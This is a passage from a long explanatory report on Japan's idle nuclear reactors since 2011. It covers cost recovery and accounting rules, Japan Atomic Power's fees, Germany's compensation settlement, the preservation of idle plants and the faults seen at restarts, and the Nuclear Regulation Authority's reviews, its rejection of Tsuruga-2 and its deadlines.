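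The economy ministry changed the accounting rules twice. In October 2013, it required companies to set aside decommissioning money in equal yearly amounts, whether or not a reactor ran, and let them continue for up to ten years after closure. They could also keep depreciating equipment still needed for dismantling, such as the containment vessel. Kansai Electric listed the new treatment of decommissioning costs in its results for that year (KEPCO, 2014).

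The second change, in March 2015, covered most of what was left, including turbines and unused fuel. A company that retired a reactor could now write off the value of these assets over ten years and recover it through regulated prices. Within days, four companies announced they would retire five reactors: Mihama-1 and 2, Tsuruga-1, Genkai-1 and Shimane-1.

All five were small and old. Mihama-1 could produce 340 megawatts, Tsuruga-1 357 and Mihama-2 500, according to Fukui prefecture, where all three stood. Much of the safety work costs nearly as much at a small reactor as at a large one, but a small reactor produces less electricity to sell. If Mihama-1 had needed an average upgrade, it would have taken about six years to recover the cost at 2013 fuel prices and 16 at 2016 prices. It was already 44 years old, and Japan's new law limited reactors to 40 years unless the regulator approved an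 extension.

The age limit already required the owners to decide soon, so the accounting change probably wasn't the main reason for the closures, though it did remove an obstacle. Six more reactors outside Fukushima prefecture closed over the next few years. Two of them, Ohi-1 and Ohi-2, were large (1,175 megawatts each), but their unusually cramped containment buildings made upgrades difficult.

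The ministry's solution spread the loss over ten years and left customers to pay it. Since fiscal 2020, they have paid through grid fees, so customers of suppliers that never owned a reactor pay too. CNIC argues that if customers must pay to retire reactors so that Japan depends less on nuclear power, the regulated household price should at least stop including the upkeep of idle ones. That seems fair. Companies could pass on the cost of keeping a reactor idle about as easily as the cost of closing it, so they had little reason to give up on one whose restart was doubtful.

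### Japan Atomic Power

Japan Atomic Power, which TEPCO and eight other power companies founded, is the extreme case. The last of its three reactors stopped in May 2011, and it has generated no nuclear power since.

Japan Atomic Power Company survives on basic fees, the fixed part of its contracts with five of the regional power companies. The fees cover its staff and maintenance whether or not it delivers any electricity. In fiscal 2011 it received 144 billion yen, including 46 billion from TEPCO and 34 billion from Kansai, according to Japan Press Weekly's *144 billion yen paid to maintain idled reactors from consumers’ pockets* (2013). Japan Press Weekly's *Japan Atomic Power Company receives 124 billion yen without producing any electricity* (2014) reports fees of about 151 billion yen for fiscal 2012 and 124.2 billion for fiscal 2013. The Japan Times put the fiscal 2014 fees at about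 130 billion yen.

By November 2024, the fees since 2011 had reached about 1.4 trillion yen, according to the business newspaper Nikkei, as quoted on a consultancy's blog, 戦略コンサルティング・オフィス (2024). If the companies have kept paying at the same average rate, the total was about 1.6 trillion yen by late 2026.

Continuing to pay protects the buyers' accounts as well as the reactors. The buyers own much of Japan Atomic Power and guarantee its bank loans, so if they stopped paying and it went bankrupt, they would have to write off their shares and repay its lenders. While the payments continue, the buyers can treat the fees as an ordinary cost of buying power and include them in the prices they charge.

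Tsuruga-1 closed in 2015, leaving Japan Atomic Power with two reactors. Tokai-2, northeast of Tokyo, has passed its safety review, and its safety work is due to finish in December 2026, according to JAIF. The NRA rejected Tsuruga-2 in November 2024. Kansai, Chubu and Hokuriku Electric each seem to pay about 10 billion yen a year for Tsuruga-2. According to its March 2026 notice, Japan Atomic Power is carrying out new surveys for another application. The notice still lists the reactor as in the periodic inspection that began on August 29, 2011.

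The blog argues for retiring Tsuruga-2 at once, because dismantling it would cost an estimated 71.6 billion yen, less than two and a half years of those fees. The comparison is a little unfair, because somebody must eventually pay for dismantling even if the reactor runs again. But each year of delay adds about 30 billion yen in fees for a reactor with little prospect of restarting.

### Who bore the cost in the end

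Shareholders bore a large part of the cost at first. In fiscal 2012, the utilities' losses equaled about half of METI's estimate of the extra fuel cost, though TEPCO's share of those losses was partly due to the accident. The losses then shrank, mostly because electricity prices rose, and customers paid for nearly all of the fuel, along with the upkeep, the basic fees, the upgrades and the write-offs.

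Lenders fared best. They lent the power companies more as the companies' finances worsened, and no regional company defaulted, including TEPCO. Taxpayers pay the interest on TEPCO's compensation money and will lose more if the fund's shares never reach their target price. The Development Bank's investments exposed taxpayers to a smaller risk.

A law passed in May 2023 also gave the owners extra operating time, at no cost to the government. It lets reactors run past the old 60-year limit by the time they spent shut down for reasons their owners couldn't readily foresee. JEPIC gives changes in safety rules, official requests and court injunctions as examples. A reactor idle for 12 years for such reasons can in principle run until it is 72, though it would have to keep passing safety reviews.

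### Germany's different bill

Days after the accident in March 2011, the German government had the country's oldest reactors shut down for three months. RWE, which owned two of them at Biblis, sued the state of Hesse over the order, and administrative courts found it unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a proper hearing. E.ON and EnBW obeyed similar orders without challenging them. Regional courts rejected their later claims for damages in 2016 because the companies could have sued when the orders were issued.

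On June 30, 2011, the German parliament passed a law that ended the operating rights of eight reactors when it took effect that August and gave the other nine closing dates up to 2022. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in December 2016. It ruled that the state could close the plants without paying their full value, but owed compensation for two narrower losses. One was electricity that RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall had been allowed to generate under an earlier law but no longer had time to produce. The other was money that owners had invested after the government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, months before it reversed that decision.

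The first attempt at a compensation law failed in the same court in 2020. In March 2021, the government agreed to pay 2.43 billion euros, of which 1.43 billion went to Vattenfall and 0.88 billion to RWE. The companies dropped their remaining cases, including Vattenfall's claim before an international tribunal.

The settlement was a little over 300 billion yen, less than a tenth of what METI says Japan's idle reactors cost in extra fuel in fiscal 2013 alone. It was only part of Germany's bill, because German customers also had to pay for replacement electricity. But it came from the public budget, covered losses that a court had defined, and ended the dispute. Japan's government gave no order that a company could challenge and never had to work out what it owed. Chubu was in much the same position as E.ON and EnBW, except that it had no order to contest.

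## Keeping idle reactors and their crews fit to run

Japan's power companies spent about 1.4 trillion yen on idle nuclear plants in fiscal 2014, partly to keep them fit to run again. Reactors have restarted after as long as 14 years with little serious damage, and most of the faults that appeared during start-up caused delays of days or weeks. Keeping experienced crews and suppliers was harder than preserving the equipment.

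### What has to keep running

A year after shutdown, the used fuel from a large reactor still gives off roughly 1 megawatt of heat, and after ten years perhaps a tenth of that. A cooling pump failure becomes less urgent with time, but the pumps still have to work. *The Long Wait*, published in EPRI Journal by a US research institute that advised the Japanese companies, notes that control rooms also stayed staffed throughout the shutdown.

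*Ageing Management of Nuclear Power Plants during Delayed Construction Periods, Extended Shutdown*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how TEPCO maintains the idle reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. TEPCO keeps the systems that cool the reactor and the fuel pool in service, along with ventilation and waste treatment, and gives them all their normal maintenance. It puts the main steam and feedwater systems, which are useful only when the reactor produces power, into preservation.

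Some of the equipment that keeps running during a shutdown is under more strain than before. At Ikata-2, on the island of Shikoku, operators sent cooling water around a heat exchanger instead of through it, because the idle reactor needed less cooling. The new route made a small pipe vibrate. In August 2016, after more than four and a half years of shutdown, workers found a crack in one of the pipe's welds. Only about 10 milliliters of water had seeped out. The owner replaced the pipe and stopped using that route for long periods at a time.

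Guards, fences and intrusion alarms have to stay too, since the fuel is still on site. TEPCO's security failures later led the NRA to bar it from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

Japanese rules also require a "special maintenance plan" for a long shutdown. TEPCO writes one when it expects a reactor to be off for a year or more, or when a reactor has been off for 300 days and looks likely to reach a year. The plan lists which machines workers will keep overhauling and which they will preserve. If a preserved machine fails unexpectedly, TEPCO can move it back to regular maintenance or inspect it more often. Before a restart, the company tests each system separately, then compares readings from the whole plant with those from the last time the plant ran.

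### What ages and what doesn't

Dan Wells, who runs fuel and chemistry research at EPRI, says nuclear plants are "not designed to sit there for 10 years and do nothing." But several of the processes that wear out a running reactor stop while it is idle.

The most important ageing process that stops during a shutdown is neutron embrittlement. In a running reactor, neutrons from the chain reaction knock atoms in the steel vessel out of place, gradually making the steel more brittle. Replacing the vessel is impractical, so embrittlement can determine how long a reactor lasts. In June 2020, the Atomic Energy Association (ATENA), a Japanese industry body, told the NRA which other ageing processes it considered negligible in unused equipment. They include metal fatigue from repeated heating and cooling, wear between moving parts, erosion by fast-flowing water, and a slow hardening of cast stainless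 steel that occurs only above about 250°C.

In an idle reactor, corrosion continues, moving parts seize, and electrical contacts develop a film that blocks the current. Concrete also keeps aging, because carbon dioxide and sea salt get into it and can eventually cause the steel bars inside to rust. ATENA assumed 20 idle years on top of 60 years of operation and concluded that the concrete would still be more than strong enough.

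### Wet and dry storage

Ordinary steel needs both water and oxygen to rust, so workers can protect a pipe by removing either one. In dry storage, they drain the pipe and keep the inside dry with warm or dehumidified air, or fill it with nitrogen. In wet storage, they keep it full of deoxygenated water, often with a rust inhibitor added. Stainless steel and lined pipes that held pure water need no special treatment.

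An idle turbine has to stay dry, and its heavy shaft needs turning now and then so that it doesn't bend. The IAEA guide also recommends keeping oil flowing through the bearings. The table shows TEPCO's treatment of other equipment.

| Equipment | Main risk while idle | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater pipes | Salt corrosion, marine growth | Drain, rinse out the salt and seal against damp air |
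| Steel pipes for steam or pure water | Rust | Drain and dry, or fill with nitrogen or oxygen-free water |
| Pumps and compressors | Seizing, bent shafts | Turn the shaft periodically |
| Generator rotor | Bending | Turn periodically |
| Motors and control panels | Damp insulation | Heaters, drying agents or nitrogen |
| Instruments | Moisture and dust | Keep powered, and cover during dusty work |
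| Water-purifying resins | Drying out | Store in oxygen-free water |

Dry storage often fails because some water stays behind. ATENA cites the US reactor Browns Ferry 1, which was shut down from 1985 to 2007. Workers had drained two of its cooling-water systems, but water left in the pipes corroded them. At a Japanese plant, a narrow pipe serving a water-level gauge turned out to be blocked after almost nine years, probably by rust from leftover water.

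One company drained and dried a reactor vessel. Radiation inside the vessel broke down nitrogen in the air, and when workers refilled it, they found that the water had become more acidic and contained a lot of nitrate. The company went back to storing the vessel full of water.

ATENA also searched the industry's database of faults since 2003 for equipment damaged by idling and found three relevant cases, including the cracked pipe at Ikata. It collected eight less serious cases from the companies' maintenance records, such as a drainage pump that seized after nearly four years and valves that had rusted shut. These small numbers are encouraging, but ATENA found its cases largely by searching for the phrase "long-term shutdown" and asking the companies, so it would have missed faults that nobody connected with idling. Most of the fleet also hadn't yet tried to restart.

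The later evidence is also mostly favorable. EPRI Journal cites reports of no significant corrosion at Onagawa-2 and Shimane-2, which restarted in late 2024 after more than 12 years offline. EPRI helped design the preservation work, so it is partly evaluating itself. But it also acknowledges that some Japanese plants, which it doesn't name, had trouble maintaining the right water chemistry and needed recovery plans before they could start up safely.

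### Crews who had never run a reactor

When Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 restarted in January 2026, TEPCO had not run a reactor for almost 14 years. A graduate who joined the company in April 2012 had reached their mid-thirties without working at a running TEPCO reactor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that about 60% of the staff due to operate units 6 and 7 had no operating experience.

TEPCO trained its operators on simulators and sent them to other nuclear plants. A simulator is a copy of the control room, connected to a computer that imitates the reactor's response. Operators can use it to practice handling accidents they will probably never see, so in some ways it is better training than an uneventful year at a real plant. It is less useful for learning what a healthy turbine hall sounds like or how to spot a leaking valve while walking through the building.

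Crews can learn those things at another plant only if one is running, and no Japanese reactor ran in 2014. No boiling water reactor like TEPCO's ran again in Japan until Onagawa-2 restarted in October 2024. Even then, no other Japanese reactor of the same advanced model as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was running. Shutting down a whole fleet therefore damages skills more than shutting down one plant for the same time, and the crews of the first reactors to restart get the least help from other plants.

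Companies could at least keep the people they had. Chubu Electric didn't reduce its staff at Hamaoka during the shutdown, and asked EPRI to help find ways to use them better. Together they narrowed about 200 possible improvements to the plant down to eight, and chose to start with sensors that would detect faults in large electric motors. They expected the sensors to pay for themselves in under four years. Chubu has since withdrawn its restart application, so the staff it kept may never run the plant.

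A power company can pay its operators to train while a reactor is idle, but a factory that makes reactor parts needs orders to stay in the business. The 2013 rules brought a lot of construction work, much of it for seawalls, buildings and backup power, while orders for new reactors stopped and routine maintenance shrank. The economy ministry counted about 20 companies that left the nuclear business after the accident. Japan Casting & Forging, which made very large steel parts, closed in 2020, and Kawasaki Heavy Industries gave up its nuclear business in 2021.

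When a supplier leaves, a plant may have to replace equipment that still works because nobody makes the spare parts. In an extreme example from the IAEA guide, construction of a plant stopped for more than 30 years, and about 70% of its components were obsolete and had to be replaced when work resumed. Japan's reactors are unlikely to come near that figure because their owners kept maintaining and upgrading them, but Japanese companies have had the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

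### What went wrong at the restarts

The table covers four restarts with widely reported problems. Idle time runs from the last shutdown before the long outage to the first start-up after it.

| Reactor | Idle time | What went wrong | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai-1, 2015 | 4 years 3 months | Seawater leaked into the condenser | About 6 days in reaching full power |
| Takahama-4, 2016 | 4 years 7 months | A valve leaked, then the reactor shut down automatically | About 5 weeks from the fault, over 14 months with the court case |
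| Onagawa-2, 2024 | Over 13 years | A tube for a measuring instrument came apart | 9 days off, 1 day in commercial operation |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, 2026 | 13 years 10 months | Three separate alarm faults | 49 days in commercial operation |

At Sendai-1, the fault was in the condenser, where seawater flowing through thousands of thin tubes cools the steam from the turbine. Nine days after start-up, instruments detected salt in the water on the steam side. Kyushu Electric held the reactor at 75% power, found holes in five tubes and plugged them. The reactor reached full power on August 31 instead of August 25.

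Kansai Electric's Takahama-4 reactor had two problems within ten days. The Japan Times (2016) reported that on February 20, 2016, before start-up, radioactive cooling water leaked from a valve because of a loose bolt. The reactor started up on February 26. Three days later, as operators connected the generator to the grid, a monitoring device around a transformer apparently detected more current than its setting allowed. The generator stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically.

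Kansai Electric Power (2017) blamed poor checking for both. Nobody had double-checked the bolt, and only the department responsible for the electrical changes had reviewed them. The company then examined 1,516 construction tasks at its three nuclear plants and improved safety arrangements in 295. Rebuilding an idle plant also carried its own risks. In January 2017, before the reactor returned to service, strong winds blew a large crane onto two buildings at neighboring Takahama-2, including the one where workers handle fuel.

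The electrical fault caused only a small part of the delay. Takahama-4 was due to return to full operation at the end of March 2016, according to Kansai Electric Power's *Schedule of Takahama Unit No. 4 Reactor Startup and Power Control Operation* (2016). The NRA accepted Kansai's report on the cause on April 6, about five weeks after the shutdown, but a district court had already ordered the reactor to stay off. It didn't return to commercial operation until June 2017. Even so, the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, told the company to take the incident seriously because it had damaged public trust, according to The Japan Times.

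Onagawa-2, on the northeast coast, restarted on October 29, 2024. Five days later, Tohoku Electric couldn't withdraw a measuring instrument from the reactor by motor, so workers pulled it out by hand. The company shut the reactor down the next day. The Japan Times (2024) reported that a guide tube had come off because someone had not tightened a nut enough. The reactor started again on November 13. Tohoku had some slack in its schedule because it had planned a shutdown of about ten days for equipment checks later that month. Commercial operation began on December 26, one day late.

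Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had the longest run of technical trouble. Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026) gives the causes:

- Just before the planned start-up on January 20, an alarm failed to sound in a test of the control rods. Fixing this took one day.
- Within hours of start-up on January 21, another control-rod alarm went off because of a wrong setting. TEPCO shut the reactor down and didn't start it again until February 9.
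- On March 12, an alarm indicated a small electrical leak at the generator. There was no leak. Vibration had damaged part of the detector, and TEPCO stopped generating for eight days to find this out and replace the part.

The January problems delayed the start of commercial operation from February 26 to March 18. The false alarm in March delayed it another 29 days, to April 16, although the reactor was off the grid for only eight of those days.

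### Damage from idling or ordinary start-up trouble

None of these faults clearly came from equipment decaying while idle. The loose bolt and nut were assembly mistakes, and two of the shutdowns were caused by wrong or badly checked settings. The detector at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa broke because the generator was running. The leak at Sendai-1 is harder to classify, since condenser tubes can corrode during a shutdown but also leak at plants in regular use.

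Genkai-3, another of Kyushu Electric's reactors, is the best example of damage from idling. It began generating again on March 25, 2018, after more than seven years idle, and five days later workers noticed steam escaping from an outdoor pipe on the non-radioactive side. Rain had got through gaps in the pipe's metal cover and soaked the insulation, and the pipe had rusted from the outside until a hole 13 millimeters long opened. Inspectors had walked past the pipe every day and checked it more closely every month, but nobody had taken the insulation off that section. Kyushu Electric had to stop generating power at the reactor, and replaced that pipe and 15 others like it.

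Idling may still have contributed to the other faults indirectly. These plants had been through years of reconstruction, with far more bolts to tighten and settings to change than in a normal inspection, and many of the people doing the checks had never seen the equipment in use. Those conditions could plausibly have led to the loose bolts and wrong settings, but this is hard to prove because the same mistakes also occur after ordinary maintenance. To prepare for the restarts, the owners of pressurized water reactors collected the start-up faults recorded between fiscal 2000 and 2009, when the fleet was operating normally. Comparing the rate of those faults with the rate since 2015 would help show whether idling contributed, but no such comparison seems to exist.

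The time from first power to commercial operation is a rough check on the effects of a long shutdown. After a routine inspection in 2026, Ohi-4 took 25 days, while Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took 59 after years offline. The long shutdown might explain the extra month, but companies are also unusually cautious at a first restart, when even a false alarm makes national news.

The delays were short compared with the shutdown. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 lost 49 days, about 1% of the time it spent out of commercial operation, so machinery was a minor reason why it took so long to return.

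### Leaving idle years out of the 60-year limit

Under the 2012 law, the owner could extend a reactor's 40-year limit once, by up to 20 years, and years spent shut down counted toward the limit. The case for counting them is weaker if an idle reactor ages more slowly. EPRI argued in a technical report for the Japanese companies that a well-preserved reactor should not deteriorate while off, and that adding the lost time to its license was reasonable.

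In July 2020, the Nuclear Regulation Authority said that how long reactors could operate was a policy question on which it should not give an opinion. This left the decision to the government, which wanted to use more nuclear power after fuel prices rose in 2022. The May 2023 law kept the 40-year limit and the possible 20-year extension, but it lets the economy minister exclude time lost to unforeseeable shutdowns from the count. This took effect on June 6, 2025.

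Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 entered commercial operation in 1996, so under the old rule it would have had to close by 2056. Excluding all 14 idle years would move the deadline to 2070. TEPCO probably won't get the full 14, because its own security failures caused part of the delay and would be hard to call unforeseeable.

The NRA wrote separate safety rules to go with the new limit. Once a reactor has operated for 30 years, its owner must assess its condition at least every ten years and get the NRA's approval for a long-term maintenance plan. Idle time counts toward these deadlines. Excluding idle years from the operating limit therefore lets a reactor run to a greater age without delaying the assessments.

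The NRA's five commissioners usually agree, but they approved these rules by four votes to one on February 13, 2023. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist who led many of the reviews of earthquake and tsunami risk, voted against. He objected that no new scientific or technical finding had prompted the change and that it didn't make reactors safer. He also pointed out that if time spent under review doesn't count, then the longer and more carefully the NRA examines a reactor, the older that reactor will be when it closes.

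Ishiwatari was right that a reactor with a longer review would be allowed to run to a greater age. A reactor on a simple site might pass in two years, while one with a possible fault under it could take ten. However, the second would not get more years of operation than the first, and the vessel's embrittlement depends on those years. His objection is stronger for things that age even when the plant is idle. Concrete and cables keep getting older, spare parts become unavailable, and a design from the 1970s falls further behind current ones. Regular inspections can deal with the concrete and cables, but they can't do much about an old design.

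## Safety review under the new rules

An idled reactor in Japan needs approval from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to restart, and the NRA has taken from 13 months to 12 years to give it. By August 2026, owners had applied for 25 reactors. The NRA had approved 18 and rejected one, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. These approvals covered only a reactor's basic design, and some owners needed another seven or eight years to finish the remaining steps.

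### The regulator

Because the old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, parliament attached the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to the Environment Ministry, which can't direct the NRA's decisions. The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament, and can't dismiss them over an unwelcome decision. A "no-return" rule is meant to stop NRA staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

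The NRA's commissioners decide whether to grant a permit, but they still have to ask the economy minister for an opinion first. They did so in 2023 for a change at Tokai-2, according to the NRA's paper on that decision.

Parliament also gave the NRA the power to backfit, or to apply new safety rules to plants that already have a license. Before 2012, a reactor that met the rules when it was licensed could generally keep running after the rules changed, and the regulator could only urge its owner to make improvements.

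The NRA's independence has limits. It decides whether a reactor meets the rules, while the government decides how much nuclear power Japan should use. The NRA also relies on reactor owners for most of its site data, which made it vulnerable to the falsification at Hamaoka.

### What the 2013 rules require

According to the World Nuclear Association, the commissioners drew on guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency, Finland, France and the United States, as well as the earlier stress tests and the provisional criteria used at Ohi, to write the new regulatory requirements of July 2013.

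The owner has to estimate the strongest earthquake shaking the site could plausibly experience and show that vital equipment would survive it. Vital buildings can't stand on an active fault, which the rules define as one that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. If the evidence for that period is unclear, the owner has to look back 400,000 years.

The owner also has to estimate the largest plausible tsunami and keep it out of the plant. These estimates have risen a lot. At Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's estimate went from 6 meters above sea level to 25.2, about 3 meters higher than the wall it built after the accident. The company planned to raise the wall to 28 meters, according to its summary of the change.

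Owners now have to plan for a plant losing all its normal power supplies, as Fukushima Daiichi did. They have to keep spare generators, power trucks and pumps in separate places that a tsunami can't reach. TEPCO's January 2026 briefing on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa also lists fire engines for injecting water and trucks carrying spare heat exchangers.

If cooling fails anyway, steam and gas build up inside the containment, the strong shell around the reactor. Operators can vent the gas to protect the containment, but this releases radioactive material. Pressure rises faster in boiling water reactors because their containments are smaller, so they need filtered vents before they can restart. TEPCO also developed a system that cools the containment with circulating water so that operators can avoid venting, and the NRA later required it.

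The 2013 rules added volcanoes, tornadoes, forest fires and flooding from burst pipes to the hazards an owner must consider. They also required owners to prepare for severe accidents. Such preparation had been voluntary until then, as Japan Atomic Power's comparison of the old and new rules shows.

Finally, each reactor needs a specialized safety facility in case terrorists crash an aircraft into the plant. Staff can use this protected backup to lower the reactor's pressure, inject water and vent gas through a filter. Because it backs up equipment that is itself a backup, the NRA lets owners restart a reactor first and finish the facility by a fixed deadline.

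### The steps of a review

An owner files three applications. The first is for a permit for the basic design, and most of the argument about faults, earthquakes and tsunamis happens at this stage. When the NRA is satisfied, it publishes a draft decision and normally takes public comments for a month.

The next application covers the detailed design, including calculations for individual pipes, supports and walls. The last covers the operating rules, such as staffing, training and emergency procedures. The NRA can consider all three at the same time. Its inspectors then check the plant before start-up and again while it is running, and it can enter commercial operation only after both checks.

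The table uses JAIF's dates. "Approval" means the basic design permit, so the last column includes time spent on the rest of the review, construction and local consent, as well as any time lost to court cases.

| Reactor | Type | Application to approval (years) | Approval to commercial operation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama-1 | Pressurized | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Takahama-2 | Pressurized | 1.1 | 7.5 |
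| Sendai-1 | Pressurized | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Sendai-2 | Pressurized | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mihama-3 | Pressurized | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Takahama-3 | Pressurized | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Takahama-4 | Pressurized | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Ikata-3 | Pressurized | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Genkai-3 | Pressurized | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Genkai-4 | Pressurized | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Ohi-3 | Pressurized | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Ohi-4 | Pressurized | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Tomari-3 | Pressurized | 12.1 | Not yet |
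| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Boiling | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 | Boiling | 4.2 | Not yet |
| Tokai-2 | Boiling | 4.4 | Not yet |
| Onagawa-2 | Boiling | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Shimane-2 | Boiling | 7.7 | 3.3 |

The median time to approval was 1.6 years for pressurized water reactors and 4.4 years for boiling water reactors. From approval to commercial operation, the medians were 1.3 and 4.8 years, respectively.

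These medians leave out seven reactors that have not been approved. Tomari-1 and 2, Higashidori-1 and Shika-2 have waited more than 12 years for a decision, the NRA rejected Tsuruga-2, and Chubu gave up on Hamaoka-3 and 4. Counting all seven as slower than any approved reactor of the same type raises the median time to approval to 2.8 years for pressurized water reactors and 7.7 years for boiling water reactors.

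### Sendai-1, Tomari-3 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

| Step | Sendai-1 | Tomari-3 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | July 8, 2013 | July 8, 2013 | September 27, 2013 |
| Basic design approved | September 10, 2014 | July 30, 2025 | December 27, 2017 |
| Detailed design approved | March 18, 2015 | Under review in 2026 | September 2, 2024 |
| Start-up | August 2015 | Planned for 2027 | January 21, 2026 |
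| Commercial operation | September 10, 2015 | | April 16, 2026 |

Sendai-1 took two years and two months in all. Its owner, Kyushu Electric, raised its estimate of the strongest shaking from 540 to 620 gal during the review. A gal is a unit of acceleration, and gravity is about 980 gal. In March 2014, once the main earthquake and tsunami questions were settled, the NRA gave the plant priority over the others.

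Hokkaido Electric applied on the same day for Tomari-3, on Hokkaido, and waited 12 years for the basic design permit. The reactor was the newest in Japan, so its age didn't cause the delay. For years, the company couldn't show that a fault on the site had been inactive for long enough. The NRA accepted in 2021 that it had, but the company still had to settle other questions, including the tsunami risk and the design of a new seawall.

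At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the basic design review took only about a third of the 12 and a half years. Most of the remaining time passed before the NRA approved the detailed design. TEPCO had put unit 7 first, and the NRA approved that unit's detailed design in October 2020, almost four years before unit 6's. A security scandal then stopped work toward a restart at both units. TEPCO finished the technical preparations at unit 6 in October 2025.

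### Why some reviews took so long

Common explanations for the slow reviews are difficult geology, too few reviewers, poor applications and changing rules. One way to compare these explanations is to look at the first day of applications. On July 8, 2013, four companies applied for review of ten pressurized water reactors, under the same rules and to the same regulator. The regulator approved Sendai-1 and 2 after 1.2 years, Takahama-3 and 4 after 1.6, Ikata-3 after 2.0, Ohi-3 and 4 after 3.9 and Tomari-3 after 12.1. It has not yet approved Tomari-1 and 2.

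A shortage of reviewers or a change in the rules could have slowed all ten, but neither easily explains a tenfold difference among them. The sites and the companies' evidence about those sites varied much more than the staffing or the rules did.

Geology caused the longest delays because owners couldn't solve the problem of a fault by strengthening equipment. At Shika, on the Sea of Japan coast, the NRA said in April 2016 that a fault under unit 1 could be active. The owner, Hokuriku Electric, kept collecting evidence, and in 2023 the NRA accepted that the faults on the site were not active. The review of unit 2 is still going on.

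It is often hard to tell bad geology from a bad application, because a fault remains a problem until the owner produces good evidence about it. Owners also changed their designs partway through review. Japan Atomic Power's 2014 application for Tokai-2 proposed an embankment against tsunamis, but the company later switched to a wall on steel piles, JAIF reported. The new wall was probably safer, but the engineers and reviewers had to work through another design.

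Staffing also affected how long reviews took. When the NRA concentrated on Sendai, other plants had to wait, and most of the boiling water reactors had applied months after the first group. Their reviews took longer partly because of their place in the queue, along with the extra work on vents. The NRA could move quickly when it had to. Takahama-1 and 2 were about to reach the 40-year limit and would have had to close without approval by July 2016. They got their basic design permits in 13 months, helped by the NRA's earlier study of the site for Takahama-3 and 4.

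Rule changes did more to lengthen the period after approval. In 2021, the NRA introduced a standard estimate of shaking from earthquakes on previously unidentified faults. Japan Atomic Power applied to add it to Tokai-2's design in June 2021 and got permission in December 2023. The review was long for a single change but probably didn't delay the restart, since the company was still building the seawall.

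### The rejection of Tsuruga-2

Tsuruga-2, also owned by Japan Atomic Power, is the only reactor the NRA has rejected. A fault known as K lies about 300 meters north of the reactor building. To pass, the company had to show either that the fault was inactive or that it did not continue under the reactor. The NRA concluded that the company had shown neither. It approved a draft rejection in August 2024 and made it final on November 13, nine years after the application.

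The World Nuclear Association says an active fault runs under the plant, but the NRA found only that it could not rule one out. Under the 2013 rules, the owner has to prove there isn't one, so uncertainty alone can keep a reactor shut down.

That test is hard to meet when the evidence is 100,000 years old, but Japan Atomic Power made its own case worse. In 2020, the NRA discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of drill samples in its application without telling the reviewers. The samples were evidence of when the fault had last moved. The NRA suspended the review twice because of problems with the company's data, so the regulator's slowness doesn't explain all of the nine years.

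### The security ban at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

In September 2020, a TEPCO employee used a colleague's ID card to enter a control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The company later found broken intrusion detectors in several places and inadequate substitute measures. In April 2021, the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant until inspectors were satisfied with its security, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco to remove fuel from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7*. TEPCO couldn't load a reactor without moving fuel, so neither unit could restart.

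The ban lasted about 32 months, until December 27, 2023. It hurt unit 7 most. That reactor had its detailed design approval and could run without a specialized safety facility for five years from October 2020. The ban used up more than half of that time. TEPCO finished loading fuel in April 2024 and completed its main equipment checks that June, but it still lacked local consent when the five years ran out in October 2025. The reactor had not run during that period, and TEPCO then began removing the fuel.

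The ban was justified on security grounds, since a plant that can't detect intruders is poorly protected against sabotage. Security has remained a weakness. In a September 2026 briefing, TEPCO acknowledged that an employee had improperly copied secret security information and kept the copies.

### Backfits and the five-year deadline

How much a backfit costs depends mostly on how long the NRA gives owners to comply. Reactors had to meet most of the 2013 requirements before they could run again. The NRA allowed more time in 2019, after new research suggested that an eruption of Mount Daisen, a dormant volcano in western Japan, could drop more ash than Kansai Electric had assumed. It ordered the company to update the designs of seven reactors that had already passed their reviews, but let the running ones continue because it saw no sign of an eruption.

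The specialized safety facilities fall between these two cases. At first, every owner had until July 2018 to build them. In January 2016, when few reactors had passed the review, the NRA changed the deadline to five years after it approved a reactor's detailed design. It expected this to be enough time.

In April 2019, companies told the NRA that they would miss their deadlines because the work was more extensive than they had expected. The NRA refused to extend the deadlines. Its chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, said the companies had been too optimistic about the construction.

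The NRA then decided that six weeks before a deadline, it would begin the hearing process for any reactor whose facility had not passed inspection, and a week before the deadline, it would order the reactor to stop. But Kyushu Electric offered to shut down the Sendai reactors itself and start their periodic inspections early. The NRA agreed not to order a shutdown if an owner promised in writing to keep its reactor off, so reactors stopped without a formal order, as they had in 2011.

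The NRA's April 2026 review of the deadlines gives the results for the first ten reactors:

| Reactor | Deadline | Facility completed | Time stopped after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai-1 | March 2020 | November 2020 | 8 months |
| Sendai-2 | May 2020 | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Takahama-3 | August 2020 | December 2020 | 4 months |
| Takahama-4 | October 2020 | March 2021 | 5 months |
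| Ikata-3 | March 2021 | October 2021 | 7 months |
| Mihama-3 | October 2021 | July 2022 | 9 months |
| Ohi-3 | August 2022 | December 2022 | 3 months |
| Ohi-4 | August 2022 | August 2022 | None |
| Genkai-3 | August 2022 | December 2022 | 3 months |
| Genkai-4 | September 2022 | February 2023 | 5 months |

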